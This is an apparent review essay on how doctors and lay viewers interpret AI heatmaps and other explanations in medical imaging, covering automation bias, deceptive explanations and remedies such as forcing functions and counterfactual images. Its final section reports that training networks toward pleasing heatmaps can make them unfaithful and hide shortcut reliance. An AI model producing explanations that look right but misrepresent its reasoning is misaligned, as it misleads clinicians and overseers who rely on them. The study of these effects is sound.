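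Without AI, their accuracy was 73.0%. The table shows the change from that level in percentage points.

| | Prediction alone | Prediction with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased model lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 points, far more than the standard model raised it. Explanations recovered 2.3 of those points, but this difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The explanations may have made accuracy slightly worse, or they may have reversed well over half of the loss. The experiment shows that such explanations do not fully protect clinicians from a biased model, but it does not show that they are useless.

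These clinicians could check the AI against the patient's history and laboratory results as well as the X-ray. But they were not radiologists, and interpreting a heatmap on a chest X-ray requires judging whether the marked region matters for the disease, which takes specialist knowledge.

### Marked boxes, heatmaps and written reasons

A randomised online experiment in 2022 compared two ways of explaining AI advice about chest X-rays to 220 American physicians. Of these, 132 were radiologists and the rest worked in internal or emergency medicine. Each read eight X-rays with advice from a simulated AI, which was right on six and wrong on two. One group saw boxes around the regions said to support the advice, and the other saw a typical X-ray of the suggested condition for comparison.

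| Physicians' accuracy | Boxes | Typical X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong advice | 23.6% | 26.1% |

When the advice was right, physicians who saw boxes did clearly better than those who saw the other display. When it was wrong, both groups did very poorly, and the difference between them was small and not statistically significant. Physicians who saw boxes also accepted the advice faster, whether it was right or wrong. Physicians' ratings of the advice's usefulness did not differ reliably between the two displays, so they were apparently unaware of the effect.

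Three radiologists, not a neural network, drew the boxes. They drew them to imitate a very good AI, and made them tighter when the AI's stated confidence was high. When the advice was right, a physician therefore saw an expert's marking of the abnormality, which is much better than what the reporting radiographers got from Grad-CAM. The study also had no group that received advice without an explanation, so the 92.8% is not evidence that boxes are better than no explanation.

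*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) tested heatmaps from a real network on 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant saw 80 X-rays, each with a finding suggested by the AI, such as pneumonia, and said whether the finding was present. The suggestions were right 70% of the time. Twenty X-rays came with no explanation, 20 with a Grad-CAM heatmap, 20 with a written explanation, and 20 with both. Participants believed they were using four different AIs, but the same image classifier made all the suggestions.

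Average accuracy across all the X-rays did not differ significantly between the four conditions, but these averages combine effects in opposite directions. When the AI was wrong, participants' accuracy was 6.2 percentage points lower with text than with heatmaps, because they accepted more of the AI's errors. Doctors seem to find fluent medical prose more persuasive than a heatmap.

The participants' preferences ran the other way.

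| | Average rank (1 is best) | Seconds per X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 2.98 | 36.0 |
| Heatmap | 3.11 | 39.6 |
| Text | 1.85 | 42.8 |
| Heatmap and text | 2.05 | 43.1 |

The doctors liked heatmaps least, and thought the AI with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the AI with text. This does not fit the idea that doctors are easily won over by heatmaps. These heatmaps were coarse, though, because the network's last feature maps had only 7 × 7 cells, and doctors looking for spinal fractures had done better with finer heatmaps than with coarse ones.

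Kayser and colleagues then tested how good explanations affect participants when the AI's answer is wrong. Three radiologists had rated each explanation's medical correctness from 1 to 7. For a heatmap, this is close to plausibility, although the researchers treat the two as separate ideas. They called an explanation deceptive if it scored high when the AI was wrong, or low when the AI was right. With deceptive heatmaps, participants were right 4.9 percentage points less often than with no explanation.

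In one example from the study, the AI wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs, but the radiologists rated the explanations highly, and participants who saw them tended to agree with the AI. Doctors can rate a heatmap highly even when the diagnosis is wrong if it marks a real abnormality that the AI has misidentified. The doctor sees that something is wrong in the highlighted area and takes this as support for the AI's diagnosis. Medical training makes doctors better at recognizing the abnormality, but it doesn't make that inference more reliable.

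When the quality of the explanation did match the correctness of the answer, heatmaps and text together worked best, 4.5 points better than heatmaps alone and 7.1 points better than text alone. These gains didn't require the heatmaps to be faithful, and nobody measured whether they were. Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system, which gives sensible highlights only for right answers, would have done very well in this experiment. A hospital can't count on such a match, because it would have to know in advance that the network's good-looking heatmaps go with its right answers.

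### An experiment in which heatmaps halved the bias

The best evidence that heatmaps protect specialists comes from Filippo Pesapane and colleagues at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan. As AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reported in 2026, six breast radiologists read the same 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart, first without AI, then with an AI's recommendations, and finally with the recommendations and Grad-CAM heatmaps.

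The researchers did not tell the radiologists that they had changed 30% of the recommendations by one category on a scale like BI-RADS. In half of these cases, radiologists saw the recommendation before making their own judgement, and the researchers counted following it as automation bias. In the other half, radiologists saw it after a first reading, and the researchers counted how often they abandoned a correct reading for the wrong recommendation. The researchers relate this second error to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to information one has already received. The term fits only loosely, since these radiologists gave up their first impression for the AI's.

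| Wrong recommendations followed | AI alone | AI with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Shown before the radiologist's judgement | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
| Shown after a first reading | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

The difference was large and appeared at every level of experience. Without heatmaps, the least experienced readers followed 41.7% of the wrong recommendations shown first; with heatmaps, they followed 20.0%. For the most experienced, the rate fell from 30.0% to about one in six. These heatmaps came from a network, unlike the drawings in the experiment with 92 radiologists, and the readers were specialists doing their ordinary kind of work. If the heatmaps caused the change, they made readers less likely to follow wrong recommendations, which none of the other experiments could show.

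That is doubtful because every radiologist used the heatmaps last, when reading the same mammograms for the third time. A month is long enough to forget many images, but perhaps not the difficult ones. By then the radiologists had also seen 200 recommendations from an AI that was often wrong, and might have learned to be wary of it. Remembering the images or distrusting the AI would reduce the bias even without heatmaps. A group that read the mammograms a third time with the AI but no heatmaps would have shown by how much.

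Altering the recommendations may also have given the radiologists a clue that they would lack in a clinic. The researchers changed the network's answer after it was produced, so a heatmap computed from the original output would still support the original recommendation and could conflict with the altered one. When a network makes a mistake of its own, this kind of conflict does not arise, because the heatmap and the answer come from the same calculation.

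It is also unclear how a heatmap could reveal a change of one category, since Grad-CAM doesn't show how strong the evidence is. The heatmaps might have worked indirectly, by making radiologists look again at the marked tissue and judge it for themselves. If so, almost any pointer to the right spot would have worked as well.

The experiment had only six readers, two at each level of experience. The odds of following the AI's wrong advice (automation bias) fell by 62% in the raw counts and by 44% in the researchers' adjusted estimate. Pesapane and colleagues present the experiment as a controlled demonstration that the bias can be reduced, not as an estimate of how often it occurs in screening. Half of the mammograms showed cancer, and the AI's error rate was far higher than a hospital would accept.

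Accuracy on the unaltered cases rose from 86.2% without AI to 90.1% with AI and heatmaps. Like the neurosurgeons' gain, this increase includes both the benefit of good advice and any effect of the heatmaps.

This result deserves more weight than a survey of how much doctors like heatmaps, but less than its size suggests. The larger randomised experiment with the biased model found a much smaller benefit, which could have been zero. The two results may be compatible, because a specialist reading a mammogram may be able to use a heatmap in a way that a hospital physician reading a chest X-ray cannot. Testing this would require specialists to read images with and without heatmaps in random order, including images on which the network had made its own errors.

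### Where doctors look

A coloured mark on a scan can be a detection mark, which shows where there may be a lesion, or an explanation, which shows a region that influenced the network's answer. A detection mark is wrong if the tissue is healthy, but an explanation that marks healthy tissue may be accurate if the network used that tissue.

Even researchers confuse explanations with detection marks. In the experiment with 92 radiologists, red meant a high probability of malignant tissue and green meant that the AI predicted none. The drawings were called heatmaps and explanations, but they worked as detection marks. The boxes in the experiment with 220 physicians were also close to detection marks. Most eye-tracking research on mammography studies detection marks too, so it can show how marks direct a doctor's gaze, but not how doctors interpret an explanation.

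Radiologists benefit from AI marks when the marks are right. Jessie Gommers and colleagues tracked the eyes of 12 radiologists who read 150 mammograms (half with cancer) with and without AI, according to Technology Networks' *AI support improves accuracy in breast cancer screening*. The radiologists detected cancer more accurately with AI. They also spent more time on the areas it had flagged and less on the rest of the breast, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*.

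Looking less at the rest of the breast is efficient only if the AI has flagged the cancer. A study by Yan Chen and colleagues, published in July 2026, examined what happens when it hasn't. Ten readers interpreted mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, with a commercial tool that marked suspicious regions, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The final test set had 60 cases, chosen so that the AI was wrong on nearly half. It missed the cancer in 14 and marked healthy tissue in another 14.

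| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, where the AI missed them (median sensitivity) | 71% | 39% |
| Healthy cases cleared, where the AI marked something (median specificity) | 21% | 39% |
| Fixations per second, where the AI missed the cancer | 0.47 | 0.44 |

The result in the first row is what automation bias predicts. Readers overlooked most of these cancers when the AI had not marked them, even though they had been able to find most of them alone. They treated the absence of a mark as a sign that no cancer was there. This would be an even worse mistake with a heatmap explanation, because a blank region can contain strong evidence against the network's answer.

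The second row is evidence that readers did not simply follow the AI's marks. When the AI wrongly marked healthy tissue, readers cleared more of these women than they had on their own. In one normal case, six of the ten readers flagged something without AI, but only two did with it, even though the tool displayed three marks. The marks scored 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Since the tool showed every region that scored 10 or more, readers may have found the low scores reassuring.

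Both rows would also follow if the readers had become less willing to flag anything in the second round. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) found a similar shift. Its radiologists also read the images first without AI and then with it six weeks later, and half of the women had cancer. With an AI that gave a verdict and image markers, sensitivity fell from 81% to 75% while specificity rose from 67% to 86%. An AI set up for ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, can make readers less willing to flag a case, and the effect is greatest for cancers the AI misses.

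The eye movements changed very little. Fixations fell from 0.47 to 0.44 per second, a drop of about 6%, which probably doesn't fully explain why readers missed nearly half of the cancers that readers had found before. Some readers may have looked at the tumour and dismissed it. The length of each fixation also fell, from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds, but the sources disagree about which cases this applies to. AuntMinnie links the fall to the cancers that the AI missed, while *Automation bias in action* (2026), the researchers' conference abstract, links it to the healthy cases that the AI marked. Only AuntMinnie's version would support the idea that readers examined the missed cancers less closely.

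Doctors' accounts of their own decisions are just as mixed. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked radiology residents why they had revised a reading after seeing an AI's output. When they changed the grade, some had noticed a finding they had overlooked, and others had trusted the AI over their own judgement. When only their confidence changed, trust in the AI was the main reason. Marks that look identical on the screen can make a doctor look again or merely reassure them.

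Ud Din and colleagues cite an eye-tracking experiment in which physicians paid no more attention to an AI's explanations when its advice was unsafe than when it was safe. The explanations were made by hand, so the experiment does not show how doctors would react to the odd patterns that a failing network might produce. But the result still matters for heatmaps, because a heatmap can warn a doctor about bad advice only if the doctor examines it.

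## Displays and working methods that reduce misreading

Some remedies try to make people examine an explanation before they accept the AI's answer. Others add information to the explanation. They address different steps between the network's arithmetic and the viewer's decision, and fixing one step may not fix the next. With a better colour scale, for example, the viewer still has to guess what the network detected in the red patch.

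### Putting back what the arithmetic removed

An ordinary heatmap does not show how strong the evidence is, whether the same evidence also fits other classes, or how much of the pattern would appear without any training. A fixed colour scale could show the first, a second heatmap for the runner-up class could show the second, and a control heatmap from an untrained network could show the third. All three are proposals that have not been tested as aids for viewers.

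With a fixed colour scale, the same colour would mean the same amount of evidence in every picture. In the toy example with two feature maps, the corner with a tenth of the evidence would be almost blue instead of just as red. But a class score has no natural maximum, so someone has to choose the value that full red stands for. The scale also wouldn't show that another class had scored higher, so the "boxer" heatmap for the photograph that VGG-16 labelled "airliner" could still be red over the dog.

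Heatmaps would need a separate colour to show evidence against a class, and it is unclear how well viewers would understand that colour. Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022, *GANterfactual*) left negative values out of their heatmaps of chest X-rays because these values had confused people in a pilot study. But participants in a study by Bin Rawshan and colleagues, who read tables of numbers, made sensible use of negative scores.

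A heatmap for the runner-up class would expose cases like Rudin's husky and flute, and the contrastive heatmaps of Elisha and colleagues show only the difference between classes. But in *HIVE*, the closest thing to a test on people, participants who compared Grad-CAM heatmaps for four classes did about as well as guessing when the network had misidentified the bird. No group in that experiment saw only one heatmap, so the extra heatmaps may still have made people more cautious.

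The control heatmap shows viewers what an untrained copy of the network would produce, so they can make the randomisation test's comparison themselves. They would need to know Yona and Greenfeld's objection that a match doesn't prove the heatmap wrong. They would also have more pictures to look at, and Shen and Huang's workers, who saw five heatmaps of each photograph, did worse than people who saw none.

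### Examples that correct an expectation

Viewers also misread a heatmap because they expect the network to judge as they do. Bayesian Teaching tries to correct that expectation with example photographs. For a photograph $x$ that the network labelled $y$, the program picks a set of examples $\tau$ with a probability that depends on a simulated learner:

$$P(\tau \mid y, x) \propto f(y \mid x, \tau)$$

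Here $f(y \mid x, \tau)$ is the probability that the simulated learner would give the photograph the label $y$ after seeing the examples. If the learner would choose "flagpole" with probability 0.8 after seeing one set of barns and flagpoles, and 0.2 after seeing another, the program picks the first set four times as often as the second.

Showing people examples and heatmaps together improved their predictions, and each seems to help in a different way. Yang and colleagues found that the examples helped people predict correct answers on unfamiliar categories, such as breeds of terrier, while the heatmaps helped them spot errors on familiar ones. In a second study, people slightly but reliably preferred examples that the program rated as helpful to random or misleading ones.

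The method depends on how well the simulated learner approximates a person. Yang and colleagues used ResNet-50, the network they were explaining, with a different final layer. This learner processes photographs much as the network does, so an example may help it for reasons that no person would see. Fitting the learner to people's answers might produce better examples, but it would require data from many viewers.

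### Changing the picture until the answer flips

A counterfactual image is a copy of the original, altered so that the network gives a different answer. On a chest X-ray, a heatmap may mark the lower part of one lung. The counterfactual image shows the same lung with the cloudy area cleared, so the viewer can see what kind of change affects the answer as well as where.

Mertes and colleagues built a program that makes such images for a network that sorts X-rays into healthy and pneumonia. One generator turns healthy lungs into lungs with pneumonia, and another does the reverse. Training penalises a generator in four situations:

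- The altered picture does not look like a real X-ray of the new kind. A separate network judges this.
- Converting a picture to the other kind and back does not restore the original.
- The generator changes a picture that already belongs to the kind it should produce.
- The classifier does not switch firmly to the other answer.

The last penalty ties the pictures to the network that they explain:

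$$L_{\text{counter}} = \mathbb{E}_x\,\lVert C(G(x)) - (0,1)\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}_y\,\lVert C(F(y)) - (1,0)\rVert^2$$

$G$ turns a healthy X-ray $x$ into one with pneumonia, $F$ turns an X-ray with pneumonia $y$ into a healthy one, and $C$ gives the classifier's probabilities for healthy and pneumonia, in that order. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the X-rays. If an altered healthy X-ray gets probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, the classifier's answer has already changed to pneumonia, but the penalty is still 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. Training therefore still favours stronger changes. Mertes and colleagues wanted this because lay people can see strong changes more easily, but they warn that specialists may find the pictures exaggerated.

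On about 3,000 test X-rays, 95% of the altered pictures changed the classifier's answer. When the program was trained without the last penalty, only 38% did. Such a program learns how sick lungs differ from healthy ones in the data, but the classifier may not use all of those differences.

The researchers then compared these pictures with two kinds of heatmap, LIME and layer-wise relevance propagation, in a study of 118 online participants. Only eight had any experience in health care. Each participant saw one kind of explanation for 12 X-rays and used a slider to blend it into the original image. The classifier was right on half of the X-rays. Participants first gave their own diagnosis and then predicted the classifier's. The researchers added the question about the participant's own diagnosis because people in the pilot study often projected their own reasoning onto the AI.

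Participants who saw counterfactual images predicted the AI much more accurately than those who saw either type of heatmap. The difference was about one and a half standard deviations, so a typical participant in the counterfactual group did better than roughly 93% of a heatmap group. The counterfactual group was also more satisfied with the explanations, and more confident in their correct predictions but not in their incorrect ones. People with LIME heatmaps trusted the AI about as much as people with counterfactual images, although they predicted it far less well.

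The gain in prediction accuracy probably overstates how much people learned about the network. Participants saw the explanation for the X-ray whose label they had to predict, and a counterfactual image reveals that label. If the slider makes the lungs cloudier, the classifier must have labelled the X-ray healthy, because the counterfactual shows what would change the label. A heatmap contains no such clue. Colin and colleagues avoided this problem by showing explanations only for practice photographs.

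Participants' written accounts of the AI are better evidence. After the task, those who had seen counterfactual images more often named cloudiness as what the AI looked for. Those who had seen heatmaps tended to name places, such as the abdomen, the spine or the armpits. They had learned where the colour appeared and concluded that the AI was looking for something about those parts of the body. The study had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether the heatmaps were useless or harmful.

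Ud Din and colleagues call this experiment the strongest evidence for explanations based on examples, which they take to include counterfactual images. Their review is about clinicians, but its largest sample consists almost entirely of lay people. *The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023) tested specialists. Two radiologists rated their confidence in each of 240 predictions by a network, once with ordinary attribution methods and once with an animation that changed the X-ray into its counterfactual. The animation made them more confident when the network had correctly reported a finding. It had no significant effect on their confidence in false alarms, so it did not help them to reject errors. With only two readers, neither result is strong evidence about radiologists in general.

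Counterfactual images may also suit X-rays better than most photographs. Cloudiness is a texture, and Mertes and colleagues expect the largest advantage where the same region matters for both answers and only its texture differs. They have not tested the method where the answer depends on which objects are present. The method also needs a separate pair of generators for every pair of classes, so ten bird species would need 45 pairs of generators and the 1,000 ImageNet categories would need 499,500. A practical system would have to cover only a few likely alternatives.

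### Naming what the network found

Concept-based displays address the same gap differently. Grad-CAM merges all of a layer's feature maps, whereas a concept-based method separates some of the patterns and reports how much each contributed. For the wolf classifier, it might give one score for snow and another for fur.

The methods differ in where the concepts come from. In TCAV, which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced alongside the experiment with cabs and captions, the user defines a concept and the method measures its influence on the network's output. A concept bottleneck network uses one layer to predict concepts familiar to people, such as features of a skin lesion, and then predicts the class from those concepts. Concept Relevance Propagation extends layer-wise relevance propagation to divide the output score among concepts as well as parts of the image.

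A user-supplied concept can only confirm or rule out something the user already suspects. This fits the shortcut experiment by Adebayo and colleagues, where the concept-based explanation led people to reject the faulty network only after a warning that shortcuts might exist. If the program finds the concepts itself, someone still has to name them and may misname a pattern, just as viewers misname a red patch.

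Most of the evidence from clinicians is about whether they like these displays. Ud Din and colleagues found six studies of concept-based explanations. In the largest, 46 clinicians at six hospitals used them with fetal ultrasound scans and judged them useful in about three-quarters of cases. In another, five gastroenterologists preferred these explanations to gradient-based heatmaps.

Studies of prostate scans come closer to comparing accuracy. In a companion to the study of ten radiologists who distrusted inaccurate heatmaps, heatmaps did not help ten readers detect lesions. In a third study, seven radiologists scored scans more accurately with an interactive concept-based display. Ud Din and colleagues conclude that the type of explanation matters at least as much as having one. However, the studies differed in design as well as display, and 27 readers in total are too few to settle the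 question.

Naming a feature may also make a wrong answer more persuasive. When six clinicians saw scores for named attributes together with typical examples, they became more confident in the AI's predictions, whether right or wrong. In the experiment by Kayser and colleagues, doctors also accepted more errors with written explanations than with heatmaps. A viewer who reads "irregular margin" doesn't have to guess what the red patch means, but still has to check whether the margin is irregular and whether that supports the diagnosis.

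### Deciding before the AI does

Better displays help only people who study them. Psychologists call a procedure that interrupts quick, habitual judgement a cognitive forcing function. Doctors already use some, such as checklists and pauses before a final diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tried three of them on people working with an AI:

- Participants made their own decision first, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their mind.
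- They waited 30 seconds for the suggestion while a message said that the AI was processing the image.
- They saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

For each photographed meal, the 199 online participants had to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements, with estimates of the carbohydrates saved and the similarity in flavour. For a quarter of the meals, it missed the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing something else. Two comparison groups saw the suggestion and explanation immediately, and one of these groups also saw a confidence figure when the AI was unsure. The table shows how well participants found the right ingredient.

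| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

Designs that forced people to think reduced overreliance by a quarter. They did not make people more accurate overall, which suggests that people also rejected more good advice. When the AI was right, people found the right ingredient for about 72% of meals if they saw its suggestion at once, and about 67% with a forcing design, by a rough calculation from the table. Whether forcing is worthwhile depends on whether accepting bad advice does more harm than rejecting good advice. Even with forcing, people did far worse when the AI was wrong than people who had no AI.

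The effect was also weaker on the full task, which required choosing the best replacement as well as the right ingredient. Overreliance there fell from 30% to 26%, which was not a statistically significant change, although correct answers when the AI was wrong rose from 3% to 9%.

The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that judging first is the best. Medical evidence also gives some reason to doubt that it helps much. In the Milan mammography experiment, wrong AI recommendations shown without heatmaps swayed radiologists almost as often when they came after a first reading as when they came before it. A first judgement gives people something to compare with the AI's answer, but they may still decide that the AI is more likely to be right.

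Participants in the study by Buçinca and colleagues rated the forcing designs as significantly more complex, but did not trust them or want to use them significantly less. These data only partly support the paper's claim that people liked the most effective designs least. Participants who trusted the AI more or liked the system better did worse when the AI was wrong. A hospital that chose a design by asking its staff which they preferred could therefore pick the one that protects them least from the AI's errors.

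Forcing also takes effort, and people differ in how much they enjoy effort. Buçinca and colleagues measured this trait, called need for cognition, with a short questionnaire. High scorers gained more on the full task. When the AI was wrong, their share of correct answers rose from 2% to 11%, while the low scorers' rise from 3% to 6% was not significant. When the task was only to find the right ingredient, both groups gained about equally.

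The amount of time added depends on the design. Doctors in Kayser and colleagues' experiment spent about 40 seconds on each X-ray, so a compulsory 30-second wait could nearly double their reading time if they did nothing useful during it. Making a first judgement adds less time when the doctor would have read the scan anyway. Buçinca and colleagues used no heatmaps, and their participants were choosing ingredients, so the size of the benefit may differ in a clinic.

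### Evidence on both sides and similar cases

A forcing function leaves users to think of reasons the AI might be wrong. Ud Din and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which Federico Cabitza and colleagues supplied those reasons. Ten readers saw evidence both for and against a diagnosis, an approach the researchers call judicial because a judge hears both sides. Readers diagnosed more accurately than with the usual single prediction, and their trust better matched the AI's performance.

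In an earlier experiment, from 2024, the same group showed 16 readers similar past cases instead of a heatmap. Diagnostic accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%, and specialists gained the most. The improvement is small for one reader but could matter across a large hospital.

These are the two successes among the review's six studies of safety. Ud Din and colleagues suggest that comparing alternatives makes clinicians reason actively, whereas a heatmap lets them look on passively. That is a reasonable guess, but the displays also gave readers extra medical information, which could have improved their diagnoses even if they thought no harder. With samples of 10 and 16, the studies also can't get better than a moderate rating under the review's rules on bias.

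Showing similar past cases avoids the problem of misreading more than it solves it. A doctor who compares a fracture with five earlier ones is judging the X-ray and does not need to know which pixels influenced the network, so this method suits tasks that focus on the image. Past cases reveal little to someone deciding whether the network is fit for use, unless the program selects them by the network's own measure of similarity.

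### Telling people what the model gets wrong

The easiest remedy is to warn people before they start. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested several versions of such a warning in a preregistered experiment, publishing their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance. The 418 participants, all ordinary British adults, each judged 15 predictions by an AI that looks for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, in photographs of skin lesions. Beside each photograph, they saw the AI's melanoma score, a score for how reliable the prediction was likely to be, and an Integrated Gradients heatmap with an expert's outline of the lesion.

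The five groups differed only in their introduction to the system. One group saw no example predictions. Three groups saw either examples where the AI's confidence was high, examples where it was low, or one of each. The last group saw one of each and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph can change the AI's prediction a great deal, even though the lesion is the same. Participants then rated each prediction from 0 to 100 for trust and for trustworthiness, and the researchers averaged the two ratings.

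| Introduction | Average trust |
|---|---|
| No examples | 67 |
| Confident examples | 70 |
| Unsure examples | 71 |
| One of each | 71 |
| One of each, and the weakness | 73 |

The only significant difference in the table was that people who learned about the weakness trusted the predictions more than people who saw no examples. But the group that learned about the weakness had also seen examples, and its rating was only two points above that of the group that saw the same examples without the disclosure. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the disclosure itself raised trust, though openness about a fault may make a system seem more credible.

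Higher trust would not be a problem if it matched the AI's performance better, so Ventura and colleagues used six measures of how far each person's ratings were from the AI's real performance. For trust, the groups with the least and the most information differed significantly on three of the six measures. The particular 15 predictions a person saw had a far larger effect than the introduction. Ratings did not get closer to the AI's performance as participants worked through the cases, although 15 cases without feedback may be too few for people to learn much.

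The introduction for all five groups included a sentence meant to counter belief projection, explaining that AI and people may reach their conclusions by very different methods and that this does not make the predictions less valid. Because everyone read this sentence, the experiment can't show whether it worked. The experiment also had no group without heatmaps, and participants never had to act on a prediction. In the experiment with 92 radiologists, who did have to make decisions, the warning videos made no significant difference.

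A warning might work better if it included instructions. A user who reads that "small changes in brightness can alter the result" still can't tell which of the 15 predictions is wrong. The warning could instead instruct the user to test a prediction by taking a second photograph and seeing whether the answer changes.

### Training networks to produce heatmaps that people like

Every remedy so far leaves the network alone. Explanation-guided learning changes it. In the classic version, the quantity that training tries to minimise has two parts:

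$$L = L_{\text{pred}}\big(f(x), y\big) + \lambda\, L_{\text{exp}}\big(h, m\big)$$

The first part penalises wrong answers. The second penalises any mismatch between the network's heatmap $h$ and a region $m$ that a person has marked, and $\lambda$ sets how much the mismatch counts. (This $\lambda$ is unrelated to the one in the theory of how viewers read heatmaps.) The hope is that a network whose heatmap covers the dog will also rely on the dog.

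In *Saliency-R1*, Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue for this kind of training in vision-language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They replace the classic version's penalties with rewards. The model writes eight responses to a question about an image, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. A response scores higher if the answer is right, if it follows the required format, and if more of the heatmap lies inside a box people drew around the relevant region. The table gives results for a model with seven billion parameters.

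| | Share of the heatmap inside the box | Strongest point inside the box |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 19% | 24% |
| Trained without the heatmap reward | 25% | 33% |
| Trained with the heatmap reward | 30% | 39% |

Adding the heatmap reward to the training also raised the model's average score on nine sets of test questions by 1.5%. A version trained on the heatmap reward alone, with no reward for right answers, scored within 0.6% of the full method. This is good evidence that the training affected more than the look of the heatmaps, because a model that had only learned to colour the right box would not be expected to answer better.

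It is weaker evidence that the heatmaps became more trustworthy. Gong and colleagues treat a heatmap that fits the box as a sign of faithful reasoning, but fitting a box that people drew shows only that the heatmap is plausible. Their heatmaps did well in deletion and insertion tests, but those tests used a model that had not yet had this training. The tests can't show that the heatmaps stayed faithful once the model was rewarded for heatmaps that fill the box.

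*Right for the Wrong Reasons* measured these properties separately, using pictures in which the researchers controlled the shortcut. They pasted items of clothing onto unrelated photographs and trained networks to name the clothing. Depending on the set of pictures, a coloured square in the corner, the background, or a tint over the whole picture usually matched the right answer. The researchers then broke the link between shortcut and answer and tested the networks again.

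The researchers compared two approaches. One penalised heatmaps that marked anything outside the clothing or departed from its outline. The other did not use heatmaps and instead used the outline to alter the training pictures, for instance by showing only the clothing.

Penalising the heatmap improved its appearance most, raising the share of the heatmap on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but it raised accuracy without the shortcut by at most 1.6 points. Altering the pictures raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points but improved the heatmaps less. Showing the clothing alone worked best against squares and backgrounds, which the cut-out removes, and did little against the tint, which also covers the clothing.

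The researchers measured a heatmap's faithfulness by altering the pixels it ranked highest and checking how strongly the network reacted. Faithfulness did not track the network's accuracy or its reliance on the clothing in the images. When backgrounds matched the answer 95% of the time, training on cut-out clothing increased both, yet heatmaps from all six attribution methods became less faithful.

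The most worrying case for a viewer came from combining both approaches on pictures with the coloured square. The network relied more on the clothing and became more accurate without the shortcut. Its heatmaps also moved onto the clothing but became less faithful, which the researchers attribute to training changing the heatmaps more than the network. The network still responded to the square to some degree, but the heatmaps no longer showed how much.

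Training that pulls every heatmap towards the object would remove the warning that a heatmap gives most reliably, a mark where the viewer would not have put one. If the network called a barn "flagpole", the heatmap would still look like an explanation for "barn", and the theory of Yang, Folke and Shafto predicts that the viewer would become more certain of the wrong label.

Neither study tested viewers, so the harm to them is still an untested prediction, and the study with the shortcuts used small artificial pictures. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* allows that this kind of training can work when the marked region contains the cause of the right answer. But a developer who wants a network to ignore a coloured square can do so more directly by removing the square from some of the training pictures. Before training with marked regions, the faulty networks often had faithful heatmaps that highlighted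 the square.
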